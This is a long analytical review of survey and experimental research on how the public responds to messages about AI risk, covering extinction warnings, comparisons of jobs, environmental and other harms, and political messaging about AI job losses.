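The 40% figure is hard to interpret because the Observatory grouped people who moved AI down the list with people who didn't move it. If 40 people in 100 had moved AI up on a whim and 30 had moved it down, the result would still have been 40%. The average estimate doesn't have this problem, since rises and falls cancel out. But as with the Harvard talk, some of the rise may come from people wanting to give the expected answer.

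In an April 2023 follow-up, the Observatory compared seven news items, each with a different group of 50 Americans. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Ranked AI higher or newly named it | Rise in average estimate of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
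| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on a warning from an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

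The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But each outlet carried a different message. A White House spokesperson answering questions may alarm people less than a scientist explaining the danger, whichever channel shows it.

The two *Time* articles differed in effect as much as any two outlets did. Yudkowsky's article, which called for AI development to be shut down, raised the average estimate by 11 points, and the other raised it by about 4. Each group also had only 50 people, so the margin of error on the difference between 48% and 30% is about 19 points, and even that difference could be due to chance.

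The sample may have put Fox News at a further disadvantage. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's unweighted American participants were mostly liberal and well educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The results might have been quite different among Fox News viewers.

Before seeing anything, about 7% of participants in December 2022 named AI among their three possible causes of extinction. By April 2023 about 12% did, a rise the Observatory attributed to news coverage after ChatGPT's release. Yet when asked directly, the people surveyed in December had put the chance of extinction from AI at 13.5% on average. Many of them probably had no firm estimate until they were asked for one, and such estimates are easy to change.

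### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard audience whose answers Kestin and Soares compared in March 2026 had much more time to consider the argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin also raised objections, such as that language models might be easier to make safe because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values.

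Participants chose among seven ranges of probability. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average, which they calculated from the middle of each range, rose by only about 6 points because 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

How much people changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

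| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. The most likely explanation is that people who knew the argument had already taken it into account. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and may be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the objections. People who know the field do argue with what they read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one AI expert complained that the assigned passage relied on the same kind of naive extrapolation as older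 predictions of human-level AI.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which weakens the measure. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might say they had known "a little" beforehand, while someone who had heard nothing new might say "a great deal". This would produce some of the pattern in the table even if both had arrived with the same knowledge.

Confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among people with little earlier exposure. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their minds. Confidence could equally have risen because an hour with one well-prepared speaker made a difficult question look simpler than it is.

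The audience was unusually concerned about extinction even before the talk. At that point, 93% agreed with the sentence about making extinction risk a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average starting estimate of the risk was also about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey didn't ask them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

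People who reject the whole idea of extinction from AI probably did not attend the talk. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which concerns the same statement, 23% of the objectors' answers rejected the claim that AI would cause extinction. Others may have left the talk early. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who stayed, the true average change was smaller than the measured one.

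### Warnings and general attitudes to AI

A brief warning that AI is dangerous does little to make people less favourable to the technology as a whole. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested such a warning on a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020, well before ChatGPT. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Others read a sentence saying that it could improve lives, both sentences, or neither.

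Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.41 among people who read the warning and 2.50 among those who read neither the warning nor the positive sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who read the positive sentence averaged 2.59, significantly more than those who read the warning, but that gap was also small. Pictures of killer robots from films had no clear effect by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, when they accompanied the warning.

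A single sentence is a weak test, and longer texts might have a larger effect. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments that used whole articles, though neither was about extinction. In the first, 862 people read about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version of the article stressed the benefits, and the other stressed uncertainty, possible harm and the problem of accountability.

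Readers of the positive version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than readers of the negative version, but only when the article gave the chatbot no particular character. When the article described the chatbot as warm or as precise, the published coefficients imply almost no difference between the two versions. Everyone read one version or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the positive version raised trust or the negative version lowered it.

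In the second experiment, 868 people read a positive or negative article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about another subject. The negative article left readers more afraid than the positive one did, but overall trust in the chatbot hardly differed between the two groups. This suggests that a message can change how people feel about AI without having much effect on how they judge a system they have just used.

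### What happens to belief and concern

The best evidence that extinction warnings change belief is the rise in capability ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because the experiments were randomised and the rise appeared twice. The Observatory and Harvard results also show rises, of 6 or 7 percentage points. These are easier to picture than Hoes and Gilardi's quarter of a point on a rating scale, but they probably include some changes that would have happened without the warning.

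Evidence on concern is weaker. The Observatory asked about concern directly and found increases for all seven news items, again without a control group. Concern may not depend much on people's exact estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that AI researchers may treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as a way of expressing uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

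It is also unclear how long these changes last. The Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but it didn't contact its own participants again. The Harvard audience answered the second survey on the same evening as the first.

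## Which harms people find compelling and which move them to act

People can believe AI is dangerous and still do nothing about it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls this the "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a request for research funding on Manifund. Majorities tell pollsters they are worried and want stronger rules, but there are no mass demonstrations and little grassroots pressure on politicians.

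Two studies have compared a wide range of AI harms to find out which ones might close this gap. Trippenbach and colleagues ran a MaxDiff test in the United States in October 2025, and Social Change Lab reported a randomised British trial in March 2026. Extinction came last in both. Jobs came first in the American test, but in the British trial they came well behind environmental damage, which the American test left out.

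### The American ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues collected their answers over two days and weighted them by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times. The table shows how the six themes ranked and which groups responded to each more strongly than others did.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
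| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second, with the least variation between messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Last | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth |

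The appeal of messages about children did not depend on having young children. Non-parents also ranked the theme second, and the strongest response came from people old enough to be grandparents. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults.

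Each theme's score is an average of only three messages, so one unpopular message can pull down a whole theme. This happened to mental health, where one message was a tiny story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it so much that the theme's average fell below zero. Without it, mental health would have averaged about zero and ranked ahead of inequality.

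Trippenbach and colleagues also tested only three messages about existential risk, and better-written ones might have been more effective. They tried to limit this problem by keeping all the messages similar in length and varying the tactic within themes. Some messages stated a risk plainly, while others appealed to what most people think or told a story. They concluded that the theme mattered more than the tactic. With so few messages, though, it is hard to separate a tactic's effect from that of the wording used.

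The test was meant to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. But like any MaxDiff test without a control group, it could only rank the messages against each other. The ranking is good evidence that Americans would rather hear about jobs than about extinction. It can't show whether a message about either would lead more people to act.

Research on climate campaigns gives reason to doubt that people know what will move them to act. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment that Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters ran with the protest group Extinction Rebellion UK. They advertised local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some adverts politely invited people to take part, and others urgently told them to. People said the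 polite version would motivate them more, but the urgent version did better in the field.

Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar warning sign about jobs, their own winning theme. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could always choose the jobs message without ever writing to a politician about it.

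### The British trial

Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments in a trial with 3,467 participants, according to the lab's own summary in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. The arguments included environmental effects, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The lab registered its plans before collecting the data.

The summary ranks the harms but gives no scores. Some scores appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder who is new to AI safety. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

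Neither account explains how the lab built this index. The scores can't be percentages of people willing to act, because the environment's score of 100 would then mean that everyone who read about it was willing. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. The lowest score isn't zero, so the lab probably didn't rescale the results to run from 0 to 100.

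If the index is proportional, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one. The practical difference depends on how large the environmental effect was. If the environmental argument raised the share of people willing to act by 10 percentage points, the extinction argument would have raised it by 1.4 points and the jobs argument by 5.8. If the environmental argument raised it by only 2 points, the extinction argument would have added 0.3 and the jobs argument 1.2, and a campaign would hardly notice the difference between them.

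The number of participants also limits how precisely the trial could compare the harms. If each person read one argument, there were about 315 people per argument. When about a quarter of people sign a petition, two groups of that size must differ by about seven percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A trial like this could reliably distinguish a very strong argument from a very weak one, but probably not the fourth strongest from the sixth.

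In its summary, the lab calls AI's environmental impacts the strongest "predictor" of willingness to act. This could mean that reading the environmental argument made people more willing to act than reading other arguments did, which would be a treatment effect. It could also mean that people worried about the environment were the most willing to act, whatever they had read. The second finding would be much less useful to campaigners. Environmentalists have been signing petitions and marching for decades, so concern about the environment may simply identify people who are used to taking action.

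According to the post, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Roughly 3% signed in the labour-market experiment by Battiston and colleagues, but they had to visit a separate website, so much of the difference may come from how easy it was to sign. The first figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which arguments produced the signatures or how many people would have signed without reading anything.

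### Anger and other emotions

According to the lab's summary of the trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The post's version is stronger, with anger as the only emotion that predicted action.

Neither version shows that making people angry makes them act. The researchers could randomly assign arguments but not feelings, and people who get angry about AI may differ in other ways from people who don't. For example, they may follow politics more closely or already distrust technology companies. Social Change Lab also expected anger to matter. Before the trial, it had named anger as a key ingredient of successful movements in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025).

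Much larger studies of climate messages found a wider range of useful emotions. *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy* reports two experiments, one in which 31,324 Americans each received one of 17 messages or exercises proposed by experts, and another with 1,986 people. Anger, guilt, sadness and hope all encouraged people to speak up for climate action. AI may be different, since few people feel guilty about it, but these results make it less likely that anger is the only emotion worth evoking.

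According to the post, people in the British trial were also moved by harm that is happening now and by concern for others, especially those they feel responsible for. Another climate experiment casts some doubt on the effect of concern for others. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter from their own child in the future. Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity.

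### Why jobs came first in one study and not in the other

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the ranking.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Date | October 2025 | Reported in March 2026 |
| Harms compared | 6 themes, 18 messages | 11 arguments |
| Environmental harm | Not tested | First |
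| Jobs | First | 58 out of 100 |
| Extinction | Last | Last, 14 out of 100 |
| What the ranking measures | Which message people find most compelling | Willingness to act |

The two studies disagree less if the environment is set aside. Jobs comfortably beat extinction in both, and in Britain they also beat harm to relationships. Jobs might not have come first in America either if Trippenbach and colleagues had included messages about water and power use. The British trial seems to have had no separate argument about children, the second-strongest theme in the American test. Its closest equivalent was harm to relationships, which also covers adults.

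The most important remaining difference is probably what each study measured. Social Change Lab notes in ZNetwork that job loss is the AI harm people mention most often without prompting, yet it ranked much lower when the lab measured willingness to act. If the British participants also mentioned it most, then Britons and Americans agree that jobs are a leading worry, and job loss ranked lower because the lab asked about action. This would fit the American focus groups, where people saw the threat to their job as a problem to solve for themselves.

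Nationality may still matter. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and living costs made Americans especially responsive to messages about jobs. They also cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, and point out that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe. But Eurobarometer mainly covers the European Union, so it provides little evidence about British views.

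The tests also took place amid different news. Trippenbach and colleagues ran theirs about two months after reports that a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and people in their focus groups kept bringing up his death. During the British trial, there was a scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of others. According to the post, angry comments about child safety surged in that week's written answers. A ranking of harms can therefore go out of date within months.

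The exact wording could matter as much as any of this. An argument that AI will take the reader's own job next year is very different from one that automation will gradually change the labour market, though both are about jobs.

Social Change Lab, which produced the British result, has ties to climate activism. Its funding request lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, and its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. In the article presenting its results, the lab urges climate organisers and donors to oppose data centres, and reports that the Climate Emergency Fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups working on data centres and AI. These ties gave the lab good reason to welcome a trial in which the environment came first. They don't show that the result is wrong, and registering the plans in advance makes it harder to tilt an analysis.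 Similarly, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, favours campaigns about everyday harms, and its test found that everyday harms do best.

Other evidence gives the environmental theme some support. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, bad news about AI's energy use changed beliefs about the environment a great deal but raised support for regulation much less. The researchers didn't ask anyone to act.

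### What turns worry into action

*UK Compass*, a 2026 survey, found that 85% of the British public want stronger laws to make AI safe. Those who favour regulation are more likely to vote and to be politically active than those who don't. This suggests that the mobilisation gap does not arise because people who worry about AI stay out of politics, but presumably because they are active on other issues.

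Some groups are also much more active than others. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Participants placed themselves on 15 scales, each between two opposing statements, and a clustering method sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups to campaigners because people in them worry about AI and often take civic action.

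The first group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, contains an estimated 20 million people. They use AI enthusiastically, join protests more than most people and worry a great deal about their own jobs. The second group, the World Guardians, contains about 31 million. They tend to be older and better off, vote reliably and sign petitions. They don't feel that their own jobs are especially at risk, but they worry about society and the climate, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

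A message about jobs might therefore work well on the first group and a message about the environment on the second. National averages hide such differences because they count people who never sign petitions the same as people who often do. Trippenbach and colleagues broke down their message test by traits such as age, sex and vote, but not by these groups, so nobody knows which messages the people most likely to become activists prefer.

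Action also depends on having something to do, and data centres give opponents more to do than most other AI issues. A data centre needs planning permission, a water permit and a grid connection, and opponents can contest each decision. In a Gallup poll cited by ZNetwork, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centres after residents generated more than 96,000 emails to the city council.

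One such campaign took place in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, where Meta proposed a data centre in February 2021 that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town's 22,000 people. Officials had negotiated with the company for two years while keeping its name out of public records. Residents organised a petition and Extinction Rebellion activists occupied part of the council building, but the council approved the project anyway. Voters then gave a council majority to a party that opposed the data centre, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in July 2022.

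The people of Zeewolde won several months before ChatGPT was released. They objected to secrecy and to a foreign company taking scarce renewable power, and they might have fought an aluminium smelter just as hard. Their success shows that a local project can mobilise people, but it is weak evidence about whether AI itself can. Environmental harms may have led in the British trial partly for a similar reason, if participants who read about data centres pictured a building that somebody could stop. A message about extinction gives people no comparable target unless it names one.

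### Whether to keep using extinction messages

Both studies advise against starting with extinction if a campaign wants large numbers of people quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid the subject because it is frightening, abstract and far from their own experience. Some people also reject the claim itself. One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought extinction risk "massively overblown" and would not join a movement focused only on that, but would join one that dealt with AI's visible harms.

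As evidence, the post compares a February 2026 march in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures. But marching takes far more effort than signing a petition, and the march wasn't purely about extinction. PauseAI UK, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised it with others including Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two groups were present in equal numbers. If the low turnout counts against extinction as a message, it also counts against present harms.

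The march also suggests an argument for extinction messages, since a movement needs a core of committed people as well as many sympathisers. Suppose one message persuades 10 people in 100 to sign a petition, and another persuades only 1 in 100, who then volunteers every weekend for years. In a trial that counts signatures, the first message would look ten times as effective, though the second may help a new organisation more. Neither study measured lasting commitment.

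Some people respond strongly to arguments about very powerful AI. In a pilot study by Wilson, after reading an article about superintelligence for about three minutes, 52% of participants had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These changes may partly reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear, and they are changes in opinion rather than action. Still, they suggest that an explanation with some detail can move people who would not be moved by a single sentence in a MaxDiff test.

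Honesty is another reason to mention extinction. A campaigner who believes that AI may kill everyone, but talks only about water bills, is hiding the main reason for the campaign. Supporters who find out may feel used, and opponents can dismiss the worry about water as a pretext. Campaigners who care about both harms don't have this problem, and they lose little by saying that they do. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that reading about extinction doesn't generally make people less worried about present harms, so a campaign could open with the harm that moves people and then explain the larger danger. The post recommends roughly this order, though neither of the two main studies tested it.

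The hardest question for campaigns about everyday harms is whether they lead to the right laws. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and suicide will produce safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and more openness from companies. All of these would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. But they admit that politicians might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without making governments better able to deal with dangerous systems.

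The post also presents this overlap as promising but calls it the least proven of its claims. It cites laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most powerful models to be more open about safety, and adds that none requires independent testing before release.

Some measures are hard to justify by everyday harms. After Zeewolde, the Netherlands restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites, but this does not limit the abilities of a model trained in another country. An international agreement to pause the most advanced systems would be expensive and would delay real benefits, and few people would accept that to save water or protect office jobs. Campaigners who want such an agreement will eventually have to persuade the public of the larger danger, even if they begin with everyday harms.

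## Messages about jobs and who gains from AI

Politicians can warn that people will lose their jobs to AI, object that a few companies will keep the profits, or do both in one speech. Job loss came first in the American ranking of AI harms, and Battiston and colleagues tested whether speeches about it change people's views. They ran the experiment in October and early November 2024, just before the US presidential election.

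### Three speeches and three petitions

The researchers randomly divided 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy into four groups. A control group of 3,304 read nothing, and each of the other groups read a different short speech by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, he called the future uncertain, listed both sets of effects and made both promises. Readers couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the speech.

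In the control group, which read no speech, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years and 24% expected it to increase them. The table shows what the control group wanted and how many percentage points each speech moved people from that baseline. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
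|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign any of the petitions | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8* |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | −1.4* | +0.9* |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | 12% | −1.3* | −3.4 | −0.9* |

The pessimistic speech had its largest effect on the reasons people gave for or against intervention, raising the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. But when participants could choose any of nine policies, all three speeches, even the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution, education and the regulation of technology companies by similar small amounts. The exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic speech supported more than readers of the optimistic one did.

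None of the speeches significantly changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing their job to AI or automation. The extra demand for intervention therefore seems to have come from concern about other workers or the country as a whole.

The three petitions matched the three speeches and were real petitions on Change.org, a petition website. The researchers gave each about 30 fake signatures so that nobody would fear being identified. The polling company allowed the link only on the survey's last page, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Of the 320 or so people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

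Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced speeches but not for the pessimistic one, which is the closest of the three to a campaign warning. The fall was also mainly in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced willingness to sign by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, they reduced it by 3 points or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

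The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, although the researchers describe the three countries as similar. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Italy and Germany.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the differences between the groups had disappeared. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which may have outweighed the effect of a speech that participants had read only once, whereas a real campaign would repeat its message.

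### Why AI had not become a polarising issue

In 2024, AI barely featured in the manifestos or Facebook posts of leading politicians in the three countries, although most voters wanted them to act on it. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters into opposing camps, and that AI didn't divide them this way. The speeches in their study mostly weakened the views people already held. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic speech made job losses a more common argument mainly among optimists.

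They measured the division with a simple index:

polarisation = 4 × (share who are optimistic) × (share who are pessimistic)

The index is 1 if half the people are in each camp and 0 if either camp is empty. Before the speeches, about 16% of those with a clear opinion on AI and jobs were optimistic and 52% were pessimistic, which gives 4 × 0.16 × 0.52, or about 0.33. Among those who signed on Change.org, the shares choosing the optimistic and pessimistic petitions give 4 × 0.12 × 0.36, or about 0.17.

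This fall is weaker evidence of moderation than it looks, because the first figure is about forecasts and the second is about policies. The balanced petition asked politicians to promote AI and protect workers, and someone who still expects mass unemployment can sign that. In an election, the parties may not offer such a middle option.

Parties may also see little to gain from campaigning on AI. Populist parties might wait because they don't see extreme views on AI among the public. The traditional centre-left and centre-right can't easily use the subject to win support for their usual policies, since warnings about jobs increase support for redistribution or regulation little more than other speeches about AI do. Parties also don't know which voters to court, because nobody yet knows which workers will lose most.

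Political parties have since begun to take different positions on AI and work. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly presented AI's effect on work as an opportunity, while the radical left most clearly wanted to restrict it. Only 2.3% of the responses politicians proposed involved compensation for people who lose out. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches were about AI and work.

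*Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that potential Democratic presidential candidates in the United States now talk about AI much more. Mentions of technology on X by 21 of them nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. The caution that Battiston and colleagues set out to explain was already fading when they published.

### The Blue Rose Research tests

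Some of the research behind Democratic messages comes from Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm. It has worked for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* combines opinion polls with experiments on campaign videos. The polls used online panels of 2,716 to 8,559 people, from December 2025 to March 2026.

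The most quoted result comes from a poll of 6,594 people on 11 March. They chose which of two priorities the government should put first:

- Help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even if this limits technology companies' profits. Overall, 58% chose this, including 67% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 50% of Trump voters.
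- Give companies incentives to innovate so that America outcompetes the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Only 20% chose this, and the other 22% were unsure.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported the first figure as nearly 60%.

The firm's experiments instead measure whether a message makes people more likely to support a Democrat. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), which is unrelated to AI, tested 21 messages this way on 5,474 people. For AI, the firm pooled tests of more than 1,000 social-media videos on many subjects from January 2025 to March 2026. It concluded that "AI-specific populism" increased support for Democrats more than other topics did. The firm plotted each video as a dot on a chart but gave no figure for the average effect.

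Its example is a script for an "American Stability Plan". The speaker warns that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that corporations want to keep all the profits. He promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, protection of incomes up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, and says corporations and billionaires will pay.

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, gives percentiles for some written messages meant for candidates for governor. The percentiles presumably compare each message with others the firm has tested.

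| Message | Change in support (points) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | +1.9 | 95th |
| Protect families from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Protect artists and writers from AI companies | +1.3 | 69th |
| Put children's safety first | +1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and Big Tech billionaires over data centres | +0.6 | 30th |
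| Oppose data centres that shift costs onto communities | +0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | +0.4 | 20th |

Even the best message won over fewer than two people in a hundred, though that could decide a close election. The firm gives no sample size or margin of error for these results. A simple comparison needs about 5,300 people in each group for a margin of error of plus or minus 1.9 points. Pollsters can use fewer if they adjust for how people voted before, but the 1.3-point gap between the first message and the one about billionaires could still be due to chance.

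The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, because populist videos did best in one and the attack on billionaires did poorly in the other. In the second, Blue Rose Research says that abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption are less effective. The attack on billionaires may have done poorly because it offers only "common-sense guardrails" on data centres, whereas the stability plan offers voters a job, a home and health care.

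### Objections to the tests

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacks the research. ITIF has its own position to defend, arguing that productivity growth brings prices down even though it eliminates some jobs, and that governments should focus on getting displaced workers back into work.

ITIF's strongest point about the polls is that the worker-protection question forces a false choice. A person may want both help for workers and incentives for innovation, and few people will happily pick an option that includes "eliminating jobs in the US". The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans would accept lower profits or slower innovation to protect workers. But ITIF goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing from such answers. In another question, Blue Rose Research offered the option that the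 government should not intervene to protect Americans from AI job losses, and only 15% chose it. Most (54%) wanted the government to ensure new jobs, and 17% preferred direct payments.

The complaint about priming is weaker. ITIF says the poll used language about a rigged economy before measuring people's views, but the phrases it quotes come from the firm's summary for readers. The question about whether America is "rigged for the elite" was in a December poll, three months before the worker-protection question. Other questions in the March poll could still have influenced the answers, since the firm doesn't show the order of the questions.

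ITIF also accuses the firm of burying its most balanced result, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's development and 41% are pessimistic. The firm put that result on the same slide as the more alarming ones. ITIF leaves out a similar question on that slide, which found 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

Mentioning AI in a question about job loss seems to have made people say they were more worried. In the March poll, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job.

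These problems with questions don't affect the vote-shift experiments, because everyone in them answers the same question about candidates. A slanted message therefore can't make the comparison unfair. The firm's partisan goal doesn't invalidate the comparison either, since a party that wants to win needs to know which messages fail. However, the party also has reasons to publish only some of the results.

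ITIF is right to object to the 75% claim. The firm gives no source for it, and ITIF says estimates from mainstream research are nowhere near it. The experiment can still measure the script's effect correctly, but some of that effect may depend on a claim that an opponent could easily attack. A campaign may not need the claim. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 Americans that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the forecasts meaningfully changed support for retraining or a basic income.

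A further weakness of the video results, which ITIF doesn't mention, is that the AI videos may have done well for reasons other than their topic. The firm can randomly assign people to videos, but the videos already exist, and those about AI may have been newer or better made, or may have promised voters more. The test measured support for a party, so it also doesn't show that anyone became more worried about AI. And because people were paid to watch, it can't show which videos they would notice elsewhere, a limit that Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* points out for message tests in general.

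### Losing work and losing out

Someone can accept the message that AI will leave people with less work or worse work without accepting the message that a few people will unfairly take the rewards, and vice versa. According to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), young adults are more likely than older people to think that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone, but also more likely to worry that it will replace jobs they depend on.

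The two messages also support different policies. Fear of losing work is a reason to create jobs, retrain workers or slow adoption, while resentment about profits is a reason to tax them or share ownership. A policy that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the other. Americans seem to want some of both. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that a plurality think every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems, but also that people prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income.

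A complaint about profits has the advantage of giving people somebody to hold responsible, whereas the Americans in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups often treated the threat to their job as their own problem. But a warning about job loss can also encourage collective action. When Golin and Rauh told workers about their risk of losing their job to automation, the workers became no more likely to plan to retrain, but said they were more likely to join a union.

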